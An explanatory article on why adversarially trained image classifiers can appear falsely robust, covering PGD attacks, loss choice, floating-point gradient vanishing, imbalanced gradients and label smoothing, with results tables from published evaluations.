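# Detecting falsely robust adversarially trained models with hard-label attacks and other checks

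## What a robust accuracy figure claims and how it can be wrong

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known about this problem for more than a decade and have not solved it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still put neural networks far behind human vision at resisting such alterations.

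Many training methods aim to make classifiers resist such alterations. Their designers usually report success as robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This figure depends on the attack as well as the model, and for some published models it was more than thirty percentage points too high.

### The L-infinity limit

A robustness claim needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and point out that without one nobody can refute the claim, or anybody can. In most of the work on image classifiers the goal is any wrong answer at all, and the attacker knows everything about the model. The capability is a limit on how far the altered image x′ may lie from the original x:

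$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon .$$

The L-infinity limit allows every pixel value to change at once, but none by more than ε. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. The customary limit is 8 levels up or down on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers write this as ε = 8/255, or as 0.031 when they scale the values to run from 0 to 1.

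Real attackers do not keep to such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited". But they defend it because it is exact and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. The limit also applies to critics of a robustness claim. Breaking a model at ε = 16/255 reveals something about it but does not refute a claim made at 8/255.

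### Why the figure is an upper bound

Write f(x) for the class that the model predicts and B(x) for the set of all images within the limit around x. The true robust accuracy on n test images is

$$A_{\text{true}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\,f(x')=y_i\ \text{for all}\ x'\in B(x_i)\,\},$$

where y is the correct class. The trouble lies in "for all". With 17 permitted levels for each of 3,072 numbers, one CIFAR-10 image can have about 10^3780 permitted variants. Random sampling is hopeless as well. Carlini and colleagues give the arithmetic for a system that fails once in a billion trials: a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

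So evaluators run an attack a, a search procedure that returns one candidate image for each test image, and report

$$A_a=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\,f(a(x_i,y_i))=y_i\,\}.$$

If a model correctly classifies every input in B(x), it also correctly classifies the one candidate the attack found. The measured figure is therefore at least as high as the true one, whatever the attack, and a poor attack makes it higher. "Robust accuracy" usually means this measured figure, which is an upper bound on the true one.

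The inequality arises because a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. One adversarial example proves that the model fails on that image, and anyone can verify it by running the model once. A failed search shows only that no adversarial example has been found yet, as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) puts it. For the same reason, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with text models, recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure used.

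Ordinary test accuracy is an unbiased estimate, and more test images bring it closer to the true value. The bias in robust accuracy shrinks only with a better search for adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls this bias the model's "obscurity" to an attack. It is the difference between the model's true adversarial risk (its expected loss on the worst permitted inputs) and the risk that the attack measures. If the loss simply counts errors, obscurity is the measured robust accuracy minus the true one. Nobody can compute it exactly, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up each image before classifying it, had a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation. Uesato and colleagues reduced this to below 10%, so the model's obscurity to the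 original attacks was more than 65 points.

Evaluators can combine several attacks by counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. The combined robust accuracy is never higher than the lowest figure from any single attack, and it is often lower because different attacks succeed on different images.

A robust accuracy figure can sometimes be refuted without running anything. In 2015, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues observed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey square.

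### The losses, the attack and the training

What the attacker wants is a change of label, and that is an awkward thing to search for. The label stays constant almost everywhere and then flips, so it has no slope to follow. Attackers therefore maximise a smooth substitute, a surrogate loss. Two are in common use. Both start from the logits z, the raw scores that the network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities p. In the notation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the cross-entropy loss is

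$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

and the margin loss, also known as the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y)=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y .$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one, meaning the model makes an error. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.4, the cross-entropy is 0.92 however the other nine classes split the remaining 0.6. The model is right if they share it evenly but wrong if one of them holds 0.5.

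The standard way to push either loss up is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big).$$

At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips any value that has left the permitted range. The search usually begins at a random point near the original image and runs for 20 to 100 steps. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

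Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues stated it as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack finds. If the inner maximum were exact, a small enough final loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation of a training image fools the network. In practice, PGD approximates the maximum, using seven steps in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so the network learns to resist the images that PGD finds.

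Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD stands in for the strongest possible attack by starting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They reasonably conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. But their evidence concerned the cross-entropy loss on networks trained in the ordinary way or by their own recipe. A different training objective changes the loss surface, so the experiment doesn't show that PGD is a good stand-in on networks trained with other objectives.

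Researchers soon did change the objective. The best-known variant is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error into the natural error (images that the model gets wrong without any attack) and the boundary error (images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary). Their training objective has a term for each:

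$$\min_f\ \mathbb E\Big\{\mathcal L(f(x),y)+\frac1\lambda\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathcal L(f(x),f(x'))\Big\},$$

where f(x) now stands for the network's whole output vector. The weight 1/λ sets how much natural accuracy to give up for robustness. In practice the second term is usually a KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it that way. The inner attack here looks for the image that changes the output most, with no reference to the correct label. At x itself the difference is zero and so is the gradient, which is why the algorithm adds a little noise before the first step.

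Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% robust accuracy for TRADES under 20-step PGD, against 47.04% for Mądry's model. With 1,000 steps the figure fell only to 56.43%, so this one kind of search had converged. But when Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four different attacks, on the same model, they got 53.08%. Weak attacks overstate robust accuracy by much more. Under one based on the older L-BFGS optimiser, TRADES appeared to keep 81.58%.

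### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they need. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients; PGD is the standard white-box attack. A score-based attacker can only submit images and read the output scores, using small differences between scores to find which changes help. In a hard-label (or decision-based) attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Small changes to an image usually leave the class the same and so give no information, which means the attacker has to search around the decision boundary, where the label flips. RayS, the Ray Searching attack (Chen and Gu, 2020), is a hard-label attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target.

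Papers use the term "black-box" inconsistently. Chen and Gu use it only for score-based attacks, Zhang and colleagues use it for transfer attacks, and many others use it for any attack without access to the weights. A reader can better judge a published claim by checking exactly what information the attacker received.

Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network in several of these ways, and the results show how much the choice matters.

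| Attack on the same network, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Transfer, 7-step PGD on a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |
| Transfer, 7-step PGD on an independently trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| White-box, FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box, 7-step PGD | 50.0% |
| White-box, 30 steps on the margin loss | 46.8% |
| White-box, 20-step PGD | 45.8% |

Every number in the lower six rows is a valid upper bound on the same quantity. Someone who had run only the weakest transfer attack could have published 86%. Uesato and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a model lost almost no accuracy under a transfer attack although its true adversarial accuracy was zero.

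An attacker who has a model's weights can compute its scores, and the scores determine the label. A white-box threat model therefore also permits attacks that use only scores or labels, and an adversarial example found from labels alone fully counts against a white-box robustness claim. Attacks that use more information usually do better, so when a hard-label attack breaks images that PGD could not, it shows that PGD missed adversarial examples.

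### Falsely robust, not robust, certified

Chen and Gu introduced the phrase "falsely robust" for models that look strong under current white-box and score-based attacks but are not. A model is falsely robust when its measured robust accuracy is far above its true robust accuracy because the attacks were too weak. The term applies to a model and its evaluation together. There is no agreed numerical threshold for how large the gap must be, and nearly every published figure drops a little under a better attack.

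A model is falsely robust when its reported robust accuracy is too high, however robust it actually is. Salvatore and colleagues used a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy. That network is not falsely robust, because nobody would mistake it for a robust one. A model whose robust accuracy figure falls from 60% to 37% was falsely robust, even though it is still far more robust than an undefended network. It loses its place in the ranking, and decisions based on the higher figure are no longer supported.

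The share of images with certified robustness is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, which lies between that share and the attack-based figure. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given image alters the prediction, though some methods, such as randomized smoothing, guarantee this only with high probability. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) sets out both bounds but then uses "robust accuracy" for the lower one. The two bounds can be close. For one network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, at ε = 0.3, Croce and Hein cite a verified lower bound of 93.32% and measured an upper bound of 93.96%. In 2020 they judged that provable methods could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at larger limits, which is why most evidence of robustness there comes from attacks.

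Jung and Szyller (2026) explain in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that the two kinds of claim also fail differently. A single counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate. A robust accuracy of 57% already means that the model failed on 43% of the images, so to refute it a critic has to find adversarial examples for many of the images that the first evaluation counted as safe.

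### The 2018 case study and the trust that followed

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. They found that seven relied on what they named obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially, each within the threat model its designers had stated.

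Obfuscated gradients are a form of gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to an attacker while the adversarial examples remain. Athalye and colleagues found three types:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step that has no derivative. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value by a row of ones and zeros, had a reported 80% at ε = 0.031 in combination with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the output and substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.
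- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness at test time, which makes any single gradient a poor guide. One defence switched off neurons at random. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step was enough to bring it to 0%.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long chain of computation before classifying. PixelDefend is the example here too. An approximate gradient through its cleaning step left an otherwise undefended classifier with 9%.

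Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims made for Mądry's adversarially trained model, which they list at 47% robust accuracy, and found no sign of obfuscated gradients in it. They also could not invalidate the much weaker claim made for cascade adversarial training, a closely related method.

The model that survived in 2018 was the product of one particular recipe, but the confidence it inspired extended to variants of that recipe, many of which their designers tested mainly with PGD. The broken defences had mostly added something to the classifier that a reviewer could learn to look for, such as an encoder, a source of randomness or a cleaning stage. An adversarially trained classifier has no such parts. It is an ordinary differentiable network that gives the same answer every time. But Athalye and colleagues had themselves distinguished obfuscation by design from an older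 observation, that a network can learn during training to have gradients that point the wrong way, and a reviewer could not see this in the code.

Three variants of adversarial training from 2019 and 2020 reported robust accuracies that were much too high. SENSE stops the inner attack as soon as it finds a misclassified image, Feature Scattering generates its training attacks without using labels, and Adversarial Interpolation alters the labels along with the images. Their reported robust accuracies were 57.23%, 60.6% and 68.7%, all well above the 47.04% reported for Mądry's model. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 34.22%, 36.64% and 36.45%. Mądry's model lost only three points in the same test, and its 44.04% was higher than the result for any of the three variants.

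## Why gradient attacks miss adversarial examples that exist

PGD finds an adversarial example only if following the gradient of its surrogate loss leads to one. For SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, the original evaluations missed adversarial examples on roughly 23% to 32% of the test images. These networks have no added component that could explain the misses, so the cause must be the gradient itself or the loss it is computed from.

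Croce and Hein give a formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. With the factor 1 − p_y taken out, it becomes

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}(x,y)=(1-p_y)\Big[\sum_{i\neq y}w_i\,\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\Big],\qquad w_i=\frac{p_i}{1-p_y}.$$

The weights w of the wrong classes add up to 1. The factor in front scales the whole gradient. The bracket gives the gradient's direction, which combines raising the logits of the wrong classes, each in proportion to its weight w, with lowering the logit of the correct class. PGD can fail because the factor in front becomes too small for the computer to represent, because the weights spread the gradient over too many wrong classes, or because raising the wrong classes' logits conflicts with lowering the correct class's logit.

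### Gradients that round to zero

When a model is very confident, 1 − p_y is tiny. In theory this doesn't hurt PGD, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel value moves by the same amount whether its gradient is 1 or 10^−30.

Computers, however, store numbers with limited precision. Neural networks usually use single precision, which has 32 bits per number and cannot represent any value between 0.99999994 and 1. Software computes the gradient as a sum, multiplying the slope of the correct logit by 1 − p_y and the slope of each wrong logit by that class's probability. Once the correct logit leads the others by about 17, p_y rounds to exactly 1, so the correct class's term becomes zero. The terms for the wrong classes remain as very small numbers until the lead reaches roughly 90 to 100, when they become zero too. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged.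 A random starting point doesn't help if the model is just as confident there.

Gradients can vanish even in networks trained without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. For one image, a 20-layer network produced the logits 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3 × 10^−43, but the calculation returned zero, so the gradient vanished too. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a usable gradient.

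When Mahmood and colleagues trained this kind of network on the simpler of their two greyscale data sets, all 1,000 test images had a zero gradient at the first PGD step. The network kept 100% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack even at ε = 255/255, where the true robust accuracy is zero because the attacker can replace any image with any other. The measured accuracy fell to zero when they used the difference between the two logits as the loss.

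The size of a model's logits doesn't affect its robustness. Multiplying all the logits by 50 leaves the highest one highest, so the model gives every image the same label as before and has the same adversarial examples and true robust accuracy. But where the highest logit led the next by 2, which gives a usable cross-entropy gradient, it now leads by 100, which gives none. Scaling the logits could therefore make cross-entropy attacks fail, whether or not anyone intended it.

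The best-documented case on CIFAR-10 comes from Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*. Most training methods work on a network's outputs. This one works on the distance between each training image and the decision boundary. Let F be the correct logit minus the largest wrong one, and let d be the distance from the image to the boundary, where F = 0. The loss for one image is, up to a weight,

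$$\max\{0,\ \varepsilon-\mathrm{sign}(F(x))\,d(x)\}.$$

The loss pushes the boundary away from a correctly classified image until they are at least ε apart, and pulls it towards a misclassified one. Multiplying the logits by 50 changes neither the sign of F nor where F is zero, so this loss does not penalize large logits.

The resulting model classifies 81.30% of the clean test images correctly. When Croce and Hein attacked it with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the cross-entropy loss, its accuracy fell only to 79.67%. The full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Plain PGD was barely more effective than Auto-PGD, leaving accuracy at 78.94% for each of three very different step sizes, with or without momentum. To confirm the cause, Croce and Hein divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 before computing the loss. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero without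 this division, and the same cross-entropy attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness with it.

This model's published robust accuracy was 43.17%, only three points too high, so Atzmon and colleagues had not reported a falsely robust model. But someone who retested it with the most common attack in its most common form would have concluded that it was almost twice as robust as reported.

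Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how large the numerical error can get. Suppose the attacker multiplies the logits by a factor c, and the model still classifies the image correctly. Then the relative error in the most important part of the gradient, the part that closes the gap between the correct class and the runner-up, is at most

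$$\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{\big|\,c\,(1-p_y^{(c)})\,\nabla_x(z_{\text{runner-up}}-z_y)\big|},$$

where p_y^(c) is the probability of the correct class after the multiplication and ε_max is the largest rounding error (2^−23 in single precision). A large c makes 1 − p_y^(c) shrink exponentially, while a very small c makes the product small directly. The best value lies in between and depends on the logits, which change as the image changes. Yu and colleagues therefore recompute it before every step.

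On the model trained by Atzmon and colleagues, a 100-step PGD attack on the plain cross-entropy loss left 79.12% accuracy. The same attack with rescaled logits left 40.12%, close to the 39.77% they list for AutoAttack. This is strong evidence that the plain attack failed because of the arithmetic in the cross-entropy loss, not because of a deeper property of the network. Attacking the margin loss works just as well, leaving 40.07% accuracy, because that loss contains no exponentials.

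Rescaling the logits lowered accuracy much less on the other fourteen CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues tested under the L-infinity limit, by between 0.6 and 3.2 points. They attribute the weakness of cross-entropy in general to floating-point error, but rescaling also changes the weights w in the gradient. Some of these smaller drops may therefore come from aiming the attack better at the runner-up class.

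### Why cross-entropy overlooks the runner-up

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it can be the same for an image that is almost misclassified and one that is far from it. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.50 for two altered versions of a cat picture. In version A, "dog" has 0.48 and the other eight classes share the remaining 0.02. In version B, each of the nine wrong classes has about 0.056. The cross-entropy is 0.69 in both cases, but the margin loss is −0.04 for A and −2.20 for B, which reflects that A is much closer to being misclassified.

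Chen and Gu use a similar argument to explain why attacks on a surrogate loss can stall. Halfway through a search, the loss is a poor guide to which candidate is most likely to become an adversarial example. This matters whenever an attack compares candidates, as Auto-PGD does each time it halves its step size and returns to the point with the highest loss so far. If a version C gave "cat" a probability of 0.45 and every other class 0.061, its cross-entropy would be 0.80. Auto-PGD would return to C and abandon A, although the network is close to classifying A as a dog.

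The next step can also go wrong. In version A, the weight w of "dog" is 0.48/0.50, or 96%, so the gradient mostly shows how to make the picture more like a dog. In version B, each wrong class has a weight of 11%, so the gradient averages the changes that would make the picture more like each of the nine wrong classes. Where brightening a pixel would make the picture more like a dog and darkening it would make it more like a truck, the two changes partly cancel. The remaining gradient mainly shows how to make the picture less like a cat.

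The margin loss deals with this by considering only the strongest wrong class, but Chen and Gu note that one can construct similar cases for it. The loss uses logits, not pixel values, to measure how far the model is from an error. Two images can therefore both have a margin of −1 even if a slight change would close the gap for one and no permitted change would close it for the other. The second-ranked class may also be a poor target if a lower-ranked class's logit could rise faster.

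Croce and Hein ran PGD with both losses on dozens of models. The figures below are for the whole CIFAR-10 test set, using 100 steps, five restarts and a step size of ε/4. Their AutoAttack results are shown alongside. The level-set model comes from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*.

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-set model | 78.94% | 40.28% | 40.22% |
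| Mądry's model | 44.83% | 45.82% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 55.24% | 54.06% | 53.08% |
| SENSE | 58.24% | 55.90% | 34.22% |
| Feature Scattering | 66.79% | 55.30% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 71.42% | 66.61% | 36.45% |

Changing the loss closes almost the whole gap for the level-set model but makes the attack slightly weaker on Mądry's model. For SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, it lowers the measured robust accuracy by about 2, 11 and 5 points respectively, which still leaves it 19 to 30 points above the AutoAttack figure.

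The gain on Feature Scattering is uncertain because measurements of it differ. Chen and Gu found a larger gain on 1,000 test images, where accuracy under attack fell from 70.4% with cross-entropy to 54.8% with the margin loss. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found no gain, with 69.35% for cross-entropy and 69.56% for the margin loss. The details of the attack evidently affect the result. In all three sets of measurements, though, a PGD attack on the margin loss misses adversarial examples for a large share of the images.

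### Imbalanced gradients

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two terms:

$$\nabla_x(z_{\max}-z_y)=\nabla_x z_{\max}+\nabla_x(-z_y),$$

where z_max is the largest wrong logit. One term raises the strongest rival and the other lowers the correct class. For a given pixel these may call for opposite changes, and then the larger term decides which way the pixel moves. Ma and colleagues speak of imbalanced gradients when one term dominates the other and steers the attack in a poor direction. The gradient can be entirely accurate and of a healthy size, so rescaling the logits is no cure.

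They illustrate the problem with a classifier that has two classes and a single number x as its input. Suppose that x starts at 0, that ε = 2, so the attacker can move x anywhere between −2 and 2, and that the correct and the rival logits are

$$z_y=\begin{cases}4 & x<-0.5\\ 3-2x & -0.5\le x\le 0.5\\ 2 & x>0.5\end{cases}\qquad z_r=\begin{cases}1.5+4(-0.5-x) & x<-0.5\\ 1-x & x\ge -0.5\end{cases}$$

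At x = 0 the correct class leads by 3 to 1. Moving right lowers the correct logit by 2 per unit, and moving left raises the rival by 1 per unit. The margin loss adds the two slopes and gets +1, so the attack moves right. Subtracting one logit from the other gives the whole landscape:

$$z_r-z_y=\begin{cases}-4.5-4x & x<-0.5\\ x-2 & -0.5\le x\le 0.5\\ -1-x & x>0.5\end{cases}$$

The margin rises from −2 at the start to −1.5 at x = 0.5. After that, the correct logit is flat while the rival logit keeps falling, so the margin falls. The attack with small steps stops at 0.5 without changing the prediction, so the model appears robust. To the left of the start, the margin first falls to −2.5 at x = −0.5, then rises steeply with the rival logit. The prediction flips at x = −1.125, well within the limit, and at x = −2 the rival leads by 3.5.

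Cross-entropy would fail in the same way, since with two classes it rises exactly when the margin does. Lowering only the correct logit would also take x to 0.5. Raising only the rival logit would work, because that logit keeps increasing as x moves left, which takes x to −2.

Real images have thousands of input values, so Ma and colleagues defined a gradient imbalance ratio to measure the conflict. They take only those input values for which the two terms have opposite signs, and split them into the set S₁, where the z_max term is larger, and the set S₂, where the −z_y term is larger. Then they add up the size of the full margin gradient over each set:

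$$r_1=\sum_{i\in S_1}\Big|\frac{\partial(z_{\max}-z_y)}{\partial x_i}\Big|,\qquad r_2=\sum_{i\in S_2}\Big|\frac{\partial(z_{\max}-z_y)}{\partial x_i}\Big|,\qquad \mathrm{GIR}=\max\Big\{\frac{r_1}{r_2},\frac{r_2}{r_1}\Big\}.$$

Suppose an input has three values, with slopes of +3, −1 and +2 for z_max and −1, +4 and +2 for −z_y. The two slopes have the same sign on the last value, so it is left out of the ratio. They have opposite signs on the first two, where the sums are +2 and +3. So r₁ = 2, r₂ = 3 and the ratio is 1.5. In the one-dimensional example, r₁ is zero and the ratio is infinite. A ratio of 1 means that neither term dominates overall, although their slopes may still have opposite signs on many pixels.

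Averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the ratio was much higher for some defences than for a network trained by Mądry's method or one without adversarial training. Among the highest were the ratios for Adversarial Interpolation, Feature Scattering and Bilateral Adversarial Training, a related method from 2019 that alters the training labels as well as the images.

To test whether the imbalance weakens attacks, Ma and colleagues ran 20-step PGD on the whole test set with four losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss and each of the margin loss's two terms alone. On the model trained by Mądry's method, the full margin loss gave a stronger attack than either of its terms, as expected. On SENSE, Feature Scattering, Bilateral and Adversarial Interpolation, the z_max term alone gave a stronger attack than the full margin loss. Adding the correct class's term therefore weakened the attack on these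 models, as in the one-dimensional example.

On these four models, cross-entropy performed almost exactly like the −z_y term alone. This may be because the wrong classes have small gradients and nearly equal weights. Their average would then contribute very little to the gradient formula, leaving the bracket close to −∇z_y.

For one image on the Adversarial Interpolation model, the margin loss was flat in the direction that lowers the correct logit and rose sharply in the opposite direction. An attack on that image could succeed by initially raising the correct logit, because this raised the logit of a wrong class even faster.

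The ratio is better for identifying models whose robustness may be overestimated than for measuring by how much. It describes the gradient at the original image, and the gradient changes as the attack proceeds. MART, an adversarial training method that gives extra weight to misclassified images, has a higher ratio than SENSE. Yet MART kept 51.50% accuracy, against 39.91% for SENSE, under a stronger attack from Ma and colleagues that works on the two terms separately before combining them.

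### How the training methods produce the imbalance

SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation each change part of Mądry's method, which runs the training attack to completion and treats the original label as the only correct one.

Feature Scattering, by Zhang and Wang, makes its label-free attacks by perturbing images to scatter their representations inside the network, then trains on the perturbed images with label smoothing. Ordinary training sets the target to 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Label smoothing takes some of the correct class's weight and divides it equally among the classes.

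Ma and colleagues count Adversarial Interpolation, by Zhang and Xu, among the methods that smooth labels, along with Feature Scattering and Bilateral.

SENSE, by Kim and Wang, stops the training attack early, but accounts of the stopping rule differ. Chen and Gu write that the attack stops at the first misclassification. Ma and colleagues write that it stops when the loss reaches a threshold, for instance when the probability of the correct class has dropped to 0.7. If Ma and colleagues are right, the network still classifies many of the training images correctly.

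Label smoothing teaches a network to give all the wrong classes the same score, whatever the picture shows. Those scores hardly vary from picture to picture, so their gradients are small. The correct class's score still has to vary, so its gradient stays large and dominates the gradient of the margin loss. Smoothing also makes the runner-up class harder to find. A target that puts half the weight on the correct class and splits the rest equally among the other nine matches version B of the cat picture exactly, so no wrong class stands out.

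The explanation for loss thresholds is similar but more tentative. Ma and colleagues start from max-margin adversarial training (MMA), in which the training attack stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. Training then repeatedly pushes back the nearest decision boundary until the boundaries with all the wrong classes are about equally far from the example. The outputs for those classes become nearly uniform, much as they do under label smoothing. SENSE also stops its attack at a fixed threshold, and it showed more imbalance than MMA. Ma and colleagues conjecture that this is because a probability threshold is easier to satisfy than a shift in the decision boundary, but they did not test this by training the same network with and without a threshold.

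They did run such a test for label smoothing. They trained the same type of large network, WideResNet-34-10, with ordinary training and with Mądry's method, each with and without smoothing at a strength of 0.5.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
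| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing seemed to raise the robust accuracy of an ordinarily trained network, which has no robustness, by nearly 11 points under PGD and 22 points under single-step FGSM. With adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by almost six points but changed accuracy under the stronger attack by no more than 0.2 points. PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 0.6 points before smoothing and at least 6.6 points after it. Smoothing also increased the imbalance ratio in both networks, with a larger increase under ordinary training.

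This is good evidence that label smoothing can create false robustness, but it does not explain everything. Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy also fell from 73.05% under PGD to 45.07% under the same stronger attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training partly counteracts the smoothing, because its attacks push each training image towards particular wrong classes, which keeps the scores of those classes from becoming uniform. Feature Scattering generates its attacks without using the labels, so it may counteract the smoothing less.

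### Restarts, momentum and larger steps

The obvious fix for a stuck search is to restart it somewhere else, which works well in the one-dimensional example. Any starting point to the left of −0.5 leads to the adversarial region, and these points cover 1.5 of the 4 available units. A random start therefore succeeds 37.5% of the time, and at least one of five random starts succeeds about 90% of the time.

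Images are harder to attack because many input values may need to start in the right place at once. If k values must do so, each independently with probability 0.375, a single start gets them all right with probability 0.375^k.

| Values that must start well | Chance for one start | Chance for 100 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.74% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0055% | 0.55% |
| 20 | 0.0000003% | 0.00003% |

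These figures show how 100 restarts can be more than enough for one model and far too few for another with the same kind of flaw. They aren't predictions, because the input values in a real network aren't independent and an attack may not need all of them to start well.

Ma and colleagues tried 100 restarts of 400 steps each, or 40,000 steps per image, which is a thousand times as many as one run of their 40-step PGD. They also tried momentum, which keeps part of the direction of earlier steps and often helps a search get past small bumps in the loss.

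| Model | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 × 400 steps | With momentum, 40 steps | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 72.48% | 70.70% | 73.25% | 45.07% |
| Feature Scattering | 68.64% | 64.10% | 70.79% | 42.16% |
| SENSE | 59.86% | 56.00% | 62.41% | 39.91% |
| Bilateral | 60.95% | 64.08% | 51.52% | 39.39% |

The extra computation lowered Adversarial Interpolation's robust accuracy by less than two points, although a drop of at least 27 points was possible. SENSE and Feature Scattering lost about four points each. Adding momentum made the attack slightly less effective on all three models.

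The small differences in this table are unreliable. Ma and colleagues write that they ran the restart and momentum attacks on 1,000 random images, but a figure like 73.25% can't come from 1,000 images, so the columns may cover different sets of images. That could also be why Bilateral appears to become more robust under the longer attack. Momentum helped only on Bilateral, by about nine points. The gaps between PGD and the stronger attack are far too large for sampling to explain.

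The one-dimensional example shows how momentum can fail. Starting from 0, the attack speeds up to the right, overshoots the peak at 0.5 and reaches about 1 before turning back. It returns to about 0, where its momentum runs out and the slope points right again. It never reaches −0.5, where the slope would start to push it further left.

PGD can find more adversarial examples when it takes very large steps. Croce and Hein also ran cross-entropy PGD with a step size of 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Compared with steps of ε/4, this lowered the accuracy of SENSE from 58.24% to 51.29%, of Feature Scattering from 66.79% to 57.31% and of Adversarial Interpolation from 71.42% to 62.52%. On Mądry's model, where the gradient is a good guide, the larger steps weakened the attack, and accuracy rose from 44.83% to 46.46%. Croce and Hein suggest that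 PGD with such large steps works as an "informed random search" on the other three models.

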